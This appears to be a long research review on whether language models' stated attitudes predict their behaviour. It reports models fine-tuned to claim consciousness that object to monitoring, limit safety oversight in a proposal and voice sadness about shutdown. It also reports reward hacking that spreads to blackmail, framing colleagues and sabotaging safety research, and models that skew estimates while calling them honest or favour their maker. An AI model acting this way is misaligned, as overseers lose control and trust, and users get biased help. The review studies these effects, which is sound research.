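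*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared three measures of altruism in 24 models. In a word-association test, the models sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" under self-interest or the interest of others. They also made 17 forced choices, such as whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all, and rated their own altruism.

All 24 models associated good words with helping others. On average they rated themselves 77.5% altruistic but made the altruistic choice 65.6% of the time, a difference Andric calls a "virtue signaling gap". Grok-4-fast had the largest gap, rating itself at 89% and choosing altruistically in 56% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated itself at 81% and chose altruistically in 85% of cases.

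The two percentages are not really comparable. The self-rating is an average of 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, which Andric converted to a percentage. The scale doesn't imply that a model with this average should make the altruistic choice 77.5% of the time, and a different set of dilemmas would have given a different gap. The models were also advising a friend, so their choices might reflect the view that it is wrong to be generous with someone else's money.

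The correlations avoid the problem of scale. Choices correlated at 0.36 with self-ratings and at 0.22 with word associations, and neither correlation was statistically significant. With only 24 models, the true correlation between self-ratings and choices could plausibly lie between about zero and 0.66. An earlier pilot with eight models found a correlation of −0.63 between word associations and choices, which shows how unreliable estimates from such small samples can be.

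Like LaPiere's study of hotels, these comparisons cannot show that an attitude can change without changing behaviour, because no model's attitude changed. They do give a reason not to treat a changed self-report as proof of a changed attitude.

### Training a model to say that it is conscious

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, normally denies being conscious or having feelings. In *The Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it on 600 short examples in which an AI says it is conscious and has emotions. They then tested it on 20 preferences that did not appear in the examples.

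Unlike the original, the fine-tuned model objected to people monitoring its reasoning, asked for a memory that would last from one conversation to the next, said it wanted more autonomy and deserved moral consideration, and sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. It showed no clear change on other questions, such as whether it would like a physical body. Control models, including one trained to pose as a toaster, did not show the same broad shift. Two other models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, shifted in the same directions as GPT-4.1 but less strongly.

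In one behavioural test, a simulated user asked the fine-tuned model to help with a proposal for analysing language models' reasoning for safety purposes. The model sometimes added clauses that limited this monitoring. It did so openly, and the user had asked it to contribute. On other tasks the models remained helpful, even when they said a task conflicted with their preferences. Chua and colleagues saw no sabotage, and report that the models acted on their new preferences only when a prompt invited them to. They caution that most of their tests measured the models' statements rather than their actions.

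The edits to the proposal don't contradict the necessity claim, because the model's conduct changed along with its stated wishes. The tasks it carried out despite its objections are a better candidate for a counterexample. It could have refused, and it said something it cared about was at stake. Its new dislike might matter less than an older commitment to being helpful, as with the woman who feeds her neighbour's cat. Or its earlier training might produce helpful behaviour whatever it now says about itself, just as long training kept the rats pressing for food they would not eat.

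Both comparisons assume that the model acquired a new attitude, but it may instead have learned to play a role. When the researchers prompted the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious, its stated preferences generally shifted in the same directions as the fine-tuned model's, and much further. Chua and colleagues leave open the possibility that the fine-tuned model is also role-playing. The similar shifts make this plausible but do not settle it, since a model that has an attitude and a model that is acting as if it did may say the same things.

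Alternatively, the training may have changed what the model treats as true of itself, and its new wishes may have followed from values it already had. A woman who learns that an old coat is hers will object to someone throwing it out, even if she values property no more than before. If GPT-4.1 already tended to say that nobody should shut down a conscious being without good reason, then training it to call itself conscious would be enough to make it object to being shut down. One could test this by asking the original model how people should treat a conscious AI.

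GPT-4.1's original denial and its later claim to have feelings are both products of training, so the denial also doesn't show what the model was like before anyone influenced it. *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) points out that developers generally train models not to claim feelings.

### Different kinds of cooperation

Because a model can be cooperative in one way and not in another, Ishikawa and colleagues measured several kinds of cooperation separately, in five models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models to express feelings, self-awareness and a will to go on existing. Each model answered questions such as whether it feared death, a copy of the original model scored the answers, and the training reinforced the highest-scoring answers. The researchers trained other copies with the scores reversed. When asked about the end of its existence,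 one version of Qwen3-4B wrote of anxiety, while the version trained the opposite way wrote that it had no self to feel anxious about. Comparing the two versions removes any effect that additional training would have regardless of its content.

The researchers then asked factual questions, sometimes adding a user's opinion about the answer. They recorded how often a model gave a definite answer and how often the answer was correct. In another test, the user replied that the answer did not seem right and asked whether the model was sure, and the researchers recorded how often the model changed its answer.

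In all five models, the version trained to express feelings gave definite answers more often, by 0.3 to 2.0 percentage points, and correct answers more often, by 0.2 to 1.6 points. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, this version also changed its answers more often when the user challenged them, by 2.9 and 1.6 points respectively, but the three Qwen models showed no clear difference.

These effects are small. For Qwen3-4B, the gain in correct answers was smaller than the variation between training runs. The measure of changed answers counts corrections as well as new mistakes, so a changed answer is not always a fault. The researchers compared two versions that they had pushed in opposite directions, so the comparison does not show which one moved away from the original.

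The results are weak evidence on whether a changed attitude must change behaviour, because the training concerned feelings and survival, and the answers to the questions affected neither. A model that would rather go on existing has no reason to answer a trivia question differently. Similarly, the schoolchildren in Genoa, Illinois, grew friendlier toward Germans but may not have met any to treat differently.

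### Telling a new attitude from a new answer

If a model describes itself differently but behaves as before, it may have a new attitude that does not guide its actions, or it may have no new attitude at all. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that a machine's self-report counts as evidence only if it is about the machine that produces it and is connected to the state it reports. A persona in the prompt makes the first condition hard to meet, since "I" may refer to the character. Fine-tuning makes the second hard to meet, because the statement may depend only on the training examples. The paper concludes that none of the systems it studied meets both conditions.

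Better evidence would come from choices in which acting on the supposed attitude means giving up something else. Suppose a model can do a task in two ways, one of which keeps its reasoning private, and the experimenter gradually makes the private way worse for the user. If fine-tuning has given the model a real preference for privacy, the model should keep choosing the private way for longer than the original model does. Such a preference might never show in ordinary tasks, just as the vase owner's loss of interest did not show until someone offered a better price. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) similarly proposes combining verbal reports with non-verbal tests of behaviour. Inferring preferences from choices has its own difficulties, and so does using outcomes a model ranks highly as incentives.

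Unlike a person, a language model can be started from the same point thousands of times, so an experimenter can measure even a small change in how often it chooses something. The test should use a fresh conversation that does not mention personas or consciousness. Otherwise, as with sycophancy, the model's earlier words may produce the behaviour. The test should also cover varied tasks, since a real dislike of monitoring ought to affect more than answers to questions that resemble the training examples.

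Researchers can also look inside a model, much as Putnam's investigators decoded the brain waves of the X-worlders. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes such an experiment on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Damping internal features linked to deception and role-play made the model report experiences more often, and amplifying them made it do so less often. Ordinary role-play would be expected to produce the opposite result. But the argument depends on the features being labelled correctly, and this model had not undergone Chua and colleagues' training. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) cites several methods for estimating from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. Applying such a method to "I do not want people to monitor my reasoning"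 might help to expose a mere performance, but it could not show that the wish influences what the model does.

Kocielnik and colleagues suggest looking for internal activity that self-reports and choices share early in processing, before they diverge. An experiment could then be modelled on one in which researchers switched off part of the brain in rats with long training, and the rats' lever pressing became sensitive to the value of the food again. If damping part of a fine-tuned model made its choices match its stated wishes, and the same change had no such effect on the original model, this would suggest that the new attitude was already there and something had been keeping it from affecting the model's behaviour.

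## Language models offered outcomes they rank highly

When a fine-tuned model says it wants privacy, it is answering a question about itself, and a different prompt may produce a different answer. Some researchers instead give a model thousands of small choices between things in the world and look for a pattern. If a model regularly picks saving people over saving elephants, and elephants over cockroaches, it seems to have preferences that nobody wrote into the prompt. The researchers can then tell the model that an outcome it favours depends on its work, and see whether it behaves differently.

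### Fitting a ranking to choices

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the method in *Utility Engineering* (2025). Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, applied it to seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They drew up four lists of outcomes: saving people of various religions, saving people from various countries, saving animals, and enacting political policies. They asked each model to choose between two outcomes from the same list, and presented each pair in both orders in case the model tended to pick whichever came first.

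A computer program then searched for the utilities that best fitted the choices. The formula takes its name from Louis Thurstone, who had students compare nationalities in pairs in much the same way:

chance of choosing i over j = Φ((uᵢ − uⱼ) / s)

Here uᵢ and uⱼ are the utilities of the two outcomes, s measures how noisy the comparison is, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. Equal utilities give a 50% chance, and with s = 1, a difference of 1 gives about 84%.

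Kimi K2.5, for example, had a fitted utility of 2.36 for saving 60 humans, 1.82 for saving two humans, 1.79 for saving 60 African elephants and −2.14 for saving one jellyfish. If s were 1 in all these comparisons, the model would choose 60 humans over two about 71% of the time, split almost evenly between two humans and 60 elephants, and almost never choose the jellyfish over any of them.

Zhou and Ackerman tested the rankings by fitting the utilities to choices from 95% of the pairs and using them to predict the model's choices on the other 5%. The average accuracy was 0.944, where guessing would give 0.5. The least accurate of the 28 rankings, one for each combination of model and list, scored 0.889. The models also almost always ranked saving more members of a group above saving fewer.

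Choices this regular are hard to dismiss as random. Developers presumably did not intend some of the preferences, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. If these preferences affected a model's work, some people could get worse help without knowing why.

However, a model that picks the elephants is only giving an answer, not saving any elephants, so its choice is closer to a stated preference than to the revealed preferences economists infer from what people buy. The choice does not show whether the ranking affects anything else the model does.

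### Advice, refusals and test scores

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, tested this in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They asked five unnamed models to compare every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, 2,556 pairs in all, and turned the choices into ratings with the Elo system used to rate chess players. Each model also ranked 36 of the recipients in a single answer, and these rankings agreed closely with the ratings, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

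The researchers then measured behaviour in separate conversations, so the models could not act on something they had just said. In one test, a user asked which of two recipients to give money to. Ratings derived from the models' advice correlated with their preference ratings at 0.94 to 0.98. When a user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

Advice of this kind can affect where people give money, but "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. Ajzen and Fishbein would have expected a strong relation because the attitude and the act have the same target. The prompt for choosing between two recipients also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

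The models sometimes declined to advise, and the researchers recorded how many attempts it took to get an answer. All five refused more often when they ranked the recipients low. Three also tended to give different reasons depending on the recipient's rank. They called the choice a personal one in at least 96% of refusals over recipients in their top quarter, but in 51% to 61% of refusals over those in the bottom quarter, where many of the other refusals appealed to neutrality. A user who received one of these refusals would have no way of knowing that the recipient's rank had made it more likely.

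Preferences had much less effect on how well the models did a task. In one test, a user said he was in a competition and would donate his winnings to a named recipient, then asked a yes-or-no question about a short passage. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to a recipient they preferred. In the one with the stronger relation, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. Another model showed the opposite pattern, but the result was statistically significant on only one of the two sets of questions. The other two models showed no clear relation.

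The researchers also gave the models longer tasks that required tools such as a web browser, and security challenges in which a model has to break into a computer system. They compared only each model's five most and five least preferred recipients, and found no significant differences. They caution that they had too few trials to detect small effects.

Slama and colleagues offer two explanations. Developers train models heavily to be helpful, and this may override a weak preference about who benefits. Or the preferences may be associations the models picked up from their training text, strong enough to produce a consistent ranking but not to guide how the models do a task. If the first explanation is right, preferences might affect behaviour more in a model trained less to be helpful. The second gives less reason to expect that, although Slama and colleagues think such effects could still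 grow in larger models.

### A prize for the best essay

Zhou and Ackerman used tasks where quality can vary by degree, because a question with one right answer leaves little room for extra effort. The seven models wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese into English. In the prompt, the researchers described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won.

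Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in the outcome offered, one from the top third of the model's own ranking and one from the bottom third. A panel of three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the outcomes. The panel called more than half of the 8,400 pairs a tie. Among the rest, it preferred the text written for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (uncertainty range 48.7% to 53.6%), which is consistent with chance. No model did reliably better on any task when offered an outcome it preferred.

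On its own, this result would be hard to interpret. The models might already have been writing as well as they could, or the judges might not have been able to tell good work from mediocre work. In either case, the experiment would have shown no effect however much the models cared about the outcomes.

The researchers therefore ran a second comparison, in which both prompts said that winning would fund a healthcare programme at a children's hospital, but one also urged the model to try as hard as it could. The text from that prompt won 76.8% of the time, and the difference was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. So the models had room to improve, and the judges could detect the improvement. If a preferred outcome had affected the writing even half as much as this urging did, the effect would have been clear in the first comparison.

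Other comparisons used the same tasks and judges.

| First prompt | Second prompt | First text wins |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Appeal to try hard | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |
| Outcome the model ranks high | Children's hospital, no appeal | 48.6% |

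The lengths of the texts show the same pattern. The appeal made essays about 17 words longer and failure reports about 66 words longer. A highly ranked outcome added less than one word to an essay and about two to a report, differences that could easily be due to chance. Larger gaps in utility did not reliably produce larger differences in quality. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays made no difference either.

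Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted preferences do not work as incentives. In this respect, the models resemble Berridge and Robinson's rats without dopamine, which licked their lips at sugar but did nothing to get it.

### What the writing experiment leaves open

An appeal to try hard differs from a reward because it changes the request. A user who asks for the best possible essay is asking for something different from a user who asks for an essay. The 76.8% therefore shows that the models can write better on request, but not that they were holding back effort as a bored student might. It is still just as useful as a check on the tasks and the judges.

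An agent can also care about an outcome and still have no reason to try harder for it. Suppose that trying hard raises its chance of winning from 50% to 77%, but the effort has a downside of 1 on the scale it uses to value outcomes. It should then try hard only if the outcome is worth more than 1/0.27, or about 3.7. If the preferred outcome is worth 3 and the other 0.5, a consistent agent will make no extra effort for either, just as the vase owner kept the vase at both 10 and 7. But it is hard to see what downside trying would have for a language model, and the better texts were only slightly longer. Even the chance to save a thousand people did not produce better writing than no prize at all.

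The models may also not have believed in the sponsor. A woman who thinks a raffle is a fraud won't buy a ticket, however much she wants the prize. The harmful outcomes are some evidence against this explanation, because they made the writing worse when they appeared in a similar competition prompt. But training to avoid anything harmful might affect a model's writing even when it treats the story as fiction. A more natural test might have a user casually mention that passing a course would lead to a career saving pandas, though the model could reasonably value one student's career quite differently from the lives of pandas.

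The result for harmful outcomes suggests that at least some strongly negative evaluations do affect the quality of a model's work, even though differences among ordinary outcomes do not. This assumes that a model would rank the harmful outcomes very low if asked, which is presumably true. Zhou and Ackerman did not take these outcomes from each model's own ranking, but chose them because developers had probably trained models to reject them.

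It would help to know how people behave in the same competition. Someone who would rather save elephants than tarantulas might write much the same essay for either. A doctor may like one patient more than another but treat both with equal care, because her standard of work doesn't depend on whom she likes. If models have learned a similar standard, that would explain why their conduct is unaffected, and the experiment would not show that their preferences are unreal.

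### Giraffe spots and company loyalty

Preferences seem to affect models' answers more when the answer itself decides the outcome. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate how many black spots there are on all living giraffes. They found each model's usual estimate, then added a note saying the user had a bet with a friend, and that an estimate above this figure would send money to a good cause and one below it to a bad cause. In other conversations they swapped the causes. Every prompt asked for the most accurate estimate.

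A model that ignored the bet would land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, averaged over nine such questions. GPT-5.6 did so about 58% of the time.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the total number of spots on giraffes, and an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. It began with 54 million, then kept reducing the number of spots per giraffe, which lowered the total to about 48 million, then about 41 million, and finally 36 million, where it stopped. A summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest. In another example, a Qwen model openly reasoned that it should aim for the good side.

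A moral value may not explain all of this. The effect was about as large when the bet's only consequence was that the user and the friend would have to run 200 metres naked. Avoiding an embarrassing result for the user may be enough to produce the effect.

Other tests varied which AI company a user was considering investing in. When the user asked how likely the AI boom was to collapse within five years, Claude models gave a lower probability if the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude. GPT models gave about the same answer whichever company the user named, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less favourable when the company was Google, its maker.

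In a similar test, a user with an interesting job had been offered a better-paid but duller one, and asked for research papers on how much interesting work matters. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper on how employees can reshape a dull job, compared with 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. The model also described the paper as more favourable to moving when the offer came from Anthropic.

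The researchers also had coding agents choose the best of four answers to each question in a series. One model had written all the answers, but the file randomly labelled them as coming from different models. On a set of mathematical proofs, a Claude agent chose answers labelled as coming from an older Claude model 37% of the time, and those labelled as coming from an older GPT model 26% of the time.

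These tests show that facts which should be irrelevant can change an answer, but they are poor evidence about whether a changed attitude must change behaviour. Betley and colleagues inferred the values mostly from the biased answers, so they would have missed a preference that didn't affect an answer. GPT models might have a mild preference for OpenAI that did not affect their forecasts about the AI boom.

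### Random picks and failed payments

Two further experiments include separate evidence of what the models liked. In the first, models rated 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100 by how much they liked them. In new conversations, a user described a group of friends in Los Angeles who could not agree on a plan, and asked the model to pick one of two activities at random. A model that picked at random would choose each activity about half the time.

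GPT-5.5 tended to choose activities it had rated highly, with a correlation of 0.82 between an activity's rating and how often the model chose it. The correlation fell to 0.53 when the model had a tool that returned the exact time, which it could have used to make a fair choice, and to 0.14 when it had a tool that tossed a coin.

The clock did not remove the bias, because the models often looked at the time before deciding what it would mean. Claude Opus 4.7 had rated climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and an evening of table service at a nightclub at 20.5. Once, it let an even number stand for the first option, which was the mountain. When that rule would have picked the nightclub, it used a different rule and picked the mountain again. A coin leaves less room for this because heads, by an obvious convention, means the first option.

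The models may have been choosing whatever they rated best for the friends. GPT-5.5's separate ratings of how good each activity would be for the user predicted its choices almost as well as its own liking did, at 0.80. With the clock, its liking still predicted its choices after the researchers controlled for the user's welfare, but welfare did not predict them after controlling for liking. For Claude Opus 4.8 without tools, welfare was the better predictor. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at the highest reasoning setting.

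The second experiment, an exploratory one in an appendix, comes closest to Zhou and Ackerman's because it also measured effort. The researchers told a model to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient, such as a charity or a political organisation. The payment tool always failed, and they counted how many times the model tried before giving up, excluding cases where it refused. Separately, the models had rated how much they would like a donation to each recipient. These ratings correlated with the average number of attempts at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

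With fewer than twenty recipients, correlations of this size are imprecise. A model might also stop sooner with a controversial recipient to avoid making a mistake, however it ranks the cause. But if the result holds up, models put more effort into some outcomes they rank highly, which the writing experiment gave no reason to expect.

### A direction inside the model

Researchers can also look for a model's preferences in its internal activity. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks, ranging from mathematics problems to harmful requests, and let them choose which to carry out. Choosing a task committed the model to doing it, so the choice was more like a revealed preference than a choice between saving people and saving elephants would be.

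After fitting a utility to each task, the researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text. They then looked for weights that would turn the activations into the utility:

predicted utility = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The product w · x is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and tasks whose activations lie further along it have higher predicted utilities. The predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen for tasks the researchers had not used to find the weights.

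Such a direction might reflect only what a task is about. If a model likes mathematics, anything that detects mathematics will predict its choices fairly well. Gilg and colleagues therefore kept the tasks the same and changed the model's attitude by adding a sentence such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt. The model then became more likely to choose tasks that involved cheese. Across the tasks these sentences targeted, the change in predicted utility correlated at about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices. Texts that carried out harmful requests scored lower than harmless ones at first, but scored higher when a prompt gave Gemma an evil character.

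The researchers then pushed Gemma's activations along the direction while it read one task and the opposite way while it read the other. Switching which task got which push changed the chance of Gemma choosing a given task from about 1% to about 99%. Pushing just as hard in a random direction had no effect.

Changing the internal activity changed the choice, so this is stronger evidence than the brain waves Putnam imagined, which only accompanied pain. In Gemma, something that behaves like an evaluation helps determine which task the model does.

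One reason for caution is that the same method did not produce a comparable effect in Qwen. The direction also separates true statements from false ones, so it may represent something broader than preference, such as approval. And a model told that it adores cheese may only be following its instructions. Gilg and colleagues reply that pushing along the direction can make a model choose a task that goes against the character in its prompt, which obedience to the prompt would not explain.

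### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation may be that some values matter more to models than others. Developers deliberately train models to avoid harm and do good, and harmful outcomes and good causes both affected what the models produced. A preference for one nationality over another is more likely to be an accident of training, and might be too weak to affect anything. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the outcomes in the writing experiment included saving 60 people and saving one cockroach, which differ a good deal in moral importance, and the leisure activities that affected GPT-5.5 were mostly trivial.

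The kind of behaviour seems to matter more. In the giraffe test, the model can identify exactly which answers will send the money to the good cause. When choosing an activity or a task, it only has to name the one it prefers. To win an essay competition, it has to write better than a rival it can't see, and no particular sentence guarantees the prize. So a preference that can change which of two answers the model gives may not be able to improve a whole essay.

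The money transfers do not fit this neatly, since they measured persistence rather than choice. But sending money to a charity is itself the outcome the model rated, whereas an essay that might save elephants is on an unrelated topic. The closer match between attitude and act may explain the stronger relation, as it did in Fishbein and Ajzen's research on people.

The effect also depends on how much freedom the instructions leave the model. A question about a short passage has one correct answer, which a model trained to be helpful will usually give. But people disagree about which charity deserves a donation, and an honest estimate of giraffe spots could be off by tens of millions. The random picks are the best evidence for this explanation, because the model and its ratings stayed the same while the tools changed. The less freedom GPT-5.5 had in interpreting the result, the less its preferences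 affected the choice. Similarly, the Claude agent that graded answers stopped favouring some labels over others on the one set where the researchers told it to load only the information needed for a fair assessment.

In the experiments so far, preferences affected models' behaviour most when the models had some freedom in how to respond and the response led directly to the preferred outcome. Freedom alone is not enough, because the models in the writing experiment were free to write better essays and did so when asked.

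### Two outcomes, or one outcome before and after

Most of these studies compare different outcomes at one time. They do not follow a model as it comes to like a single outcome more or less, which is what the necessity claim is about. Wicker's correlations had a similar weakness because they compared different people. The comparisons here are better in one respect, because the same model writes both essays from the same starting state, and only the prize differs.

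Suppose that Kimi K2.5 writes equally good essays whether the prize is 60 elephants or one jellyfish. If it later ranked the elephants no higher than it now ranks the jellyfish, we would expect its essays for the elephants to stay the same. This assumes that a prize affects the writing only through how highly the model ranks it. But the word "elephants" might affect an essay in other ways, and whatever changed the ranking might also change the writing.

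The experiment with Gemma and Qwen is the exception, because the sentence about cheese changed a model's attitude toward the same tasks, and its choices changed too. This supports a version of the necessity claim, though an unsurprising one, since the attitude was a preference between tasks and the behaviour was a choice between them.

A more demanding test would combine the two approaches. Researchers could tell a model that it adores elephants, or push its activations along the preference direction while it reads about them, and confirm that it now picks elephants over outcomes it used to rank higher. They could then offer to save elephants if its essay wins. If the essay got no better, even though the model was able to write a better one, the new preference would have changed only its choices between outcomes.

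## Language models that cheat in training with and without permission

The woman who dislikes her neighbour treats him no differently and still feeds his cat, but her dislike may affect what she does elsewhere, such as making her speak sharply about him to her sister. Some experiments on language models that cheat seem to show the same pattern. Researchers changed a sentence or two in the instructions that models received during training. The models cheated with either version, but behaved very differently on tests unrelated to cheating.

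### Passing the test without doing the work

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by exploiting its test instead of doing the work. Suppose a model has to write a program that adds up any list of numbers, and the test checks only that the program prints 6 for the list 1, 2, 3. A program that always prints 6 will pass. In reinforcement learning, the reward for passing makes the model more likely to write such programs again.

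In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B a set of 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so a correct program would fail. The model could pass by writing a program that stopped before the checks ran, or one that detected the test's inputs and returned the expected answers. The prompt included hints about these tricks.

### From cheating to wider harm

In 2025, Jan Betley and several co-authors found that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws for users who had not asked for them and were not warned. In conversations unrelated to code, these models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

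In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that reward hacking can lead to other misbehaviour. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks from the company's real training also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to accept the aims of their training.

Dubiński and colleagues report that when the training prompt said cheating was acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but their wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. Further safety training on chat-style prompts was less reliable. It removed the misalignment from chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent.

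Jose and Stastny found a similar pattern. In some of their training runs, the prompt included the words "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". They tested the models in scenarios unrelated to coding. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor it. In another, it could falsely accuse a human colleague of breaking financial rules, so that a trading firm would give the AI a larger role. Models that had learned to cheat with permission scored about the same on these tests as models that had never learned to cheat, while those that had learned to cheat without permission behaved worse.

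Other attempts have given less clear results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four openly available models, and all four learned to cheat when the prompt described the tricks, even though it also forbade them. The wider harm varied a great deal between models. One 32-billion-parameter model framed its colleague in 27% of trials, while the largest, a 120-billion-parameter model, got hardly any worse. Permission to cheat did not measurably reduce misalignment, but there was so little to reduce, and the error bars were so wide, that Golechha and colleagues agreed with a commenter that this result shows little.

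### The same code for a class

Betley and co-authors had already compared models trained to give identical answers to different requests. In one set of examples, users asked for ordinary code and the assistant gave them insecure code. In the other, users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class, and the assistant gave the same answers. Training on the first set made models broadly misaligned, but training on the second set, or on a third set with secure code, did not.

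Insecure code alone therefore doesn't explain the wider harm. Betley and co-authors suggested that the teaching examples are consistent with an assistant that means no harm. Malice is a more natural explanation when a user asks for ordinary code and gets code with a hidden flaw.

### Asking for the fault in advance

In two papers from October 2025, researchers turned this into a general method called inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, and they remove that instruction when they use the model.

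Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals, so it had learned only the habit that the prompt did not mention.

They then trained models on three sets of examples that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking, and odd tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompt greatly reduced the wider misalignment. Without that prompt, the models still showed the narrow behaviour in their training examples.

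This instruction does not give permission. It presents the insecure code as the work of an evil assistant, so it would be a strange way to teach a model that insecure code is acceptable. Tan and colleagues propose instead that the prompt makes the answers less surprising, so training has less to change in the model. Suppose an answer has a 1% chance under an ordinary prompt and a 50% chance under one that asks for it. To make the answer almost certain, training must multiply its chance by about 100 in the first case but only by two in the second. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures the prompt's contribution as

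log(chance with the prompt) − log(chance without it)

With natural logarithms, this is about 3.9 here. Training would have to raise the logarithm by about 4.6 without the prompt, but only by the remaining 0.7 with it.

In the second paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on programs that passed one visible test but failed on other inputs, with an instruction to write exactly that kind of program. When they removed the instruction, the model cheated less and wrote more correct programs than one trained on the same examples without it, so behaviour toward the object did change here. The two papers' results may differ because Tan and colleagues' instruction described general malice, while this one described the cheating itself.

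In a comment on *Inoculation prompting*, a post about this work, a member of the project says the researchers originally thought the method worked by making the instruction match the behaviour, so that the model would not learn to disobey. The commenter now thinks it works by prompting the model to behave worse than the training examples, so that training does not strengthen a cheating character.

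The method also has limits. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that models trained this way rarely learned to correct a user's wrong answer to a math problem. Correcting a mistake is harder than not praising it, because the model has to find the right answer.

### A model that approves of cheating

In all these experiments, the researchers changed an instruction and we have to infer that this changed the model's attitude toward cheating. The inference is natural because people draw similar distinctions. Someone who bluffs at poker does not usually start lying to her friends, since the game allows bluffing. If she cheated at poker and came to think of herself as a cheat, she might behave worse elsewhere too. But permission could also work by changing how the model understands the task, without changing how it evaluates cheating.

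Jose and Stastny tried to change a model's attitude to cheating before the cheating began. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents, such as a magazine article dated 2035, that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, held to this view in debates, and rated examples of its own cheating more favourably than the original model did. Next, the researchers trained it to cheat, without giving it permission in the prompt.

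The model that had read the documents ended up more misaligned than models that learned to cheat without reading them. On a combined score, where higher is worse, its training runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, and the other models' runs from 0.25 to 0.36. Some of this gap existed before the cheating, because the documents alone made the model much more likely to fail the blackmail test. When that test is left out of the score, learning to cheat raised the score of the model with the documents from 0.298 to 0.432, and the original model's from 0.265 to 0.298.

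The model's answers approved of cheating, and the approval seemed sincere by every test the researchers tried, but it did not protect the model. Either the documents had changed little besides its answers, or approval of cheating is not what protects a model. Jose and Stastny favour the first explanation because they think the original training had linked cheating to bad conduct in general, and the documents were too few to break this link.

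However, documents could create a new link between cheating and moral reasoning. Another set described AI systems that cheat as judging acts only by their consequences. After training on these documents and learning to cheat, the model cited consequences as the reason for its moral judgements much more often. The original model showed no such change after learning to cheat. These results come from one model and one set of coding problems, and a larger set of documents might have worked better.

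### Behaviour tied to the prompt

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that part of the effect has a simpler cause. If every training example contains the same sentence, the model may learn to behave in the new way mainly when that sentence is present. The usual tests leave the sentence out, so the misalignment seems to disappear. Similarly, if a rat presses a lever out of habit when it sees its familiar cage, an observer who watched it only in other places would miss the habit.

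The two accounts make different predictions.

| Test | If the model has come to tolerate cheating | If the prompt acts as a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Put the training prompt into unrelated tests | Little misalignment | Misalignment returns |
| Use similar words with the opposite meaning | Little misalignment | Misalignment returns |
| Train with an irrelevant sentence instead of permission | No protection | Protection |
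| Train with permission in thousands of wordings | Protection remains | Protection shrinks |

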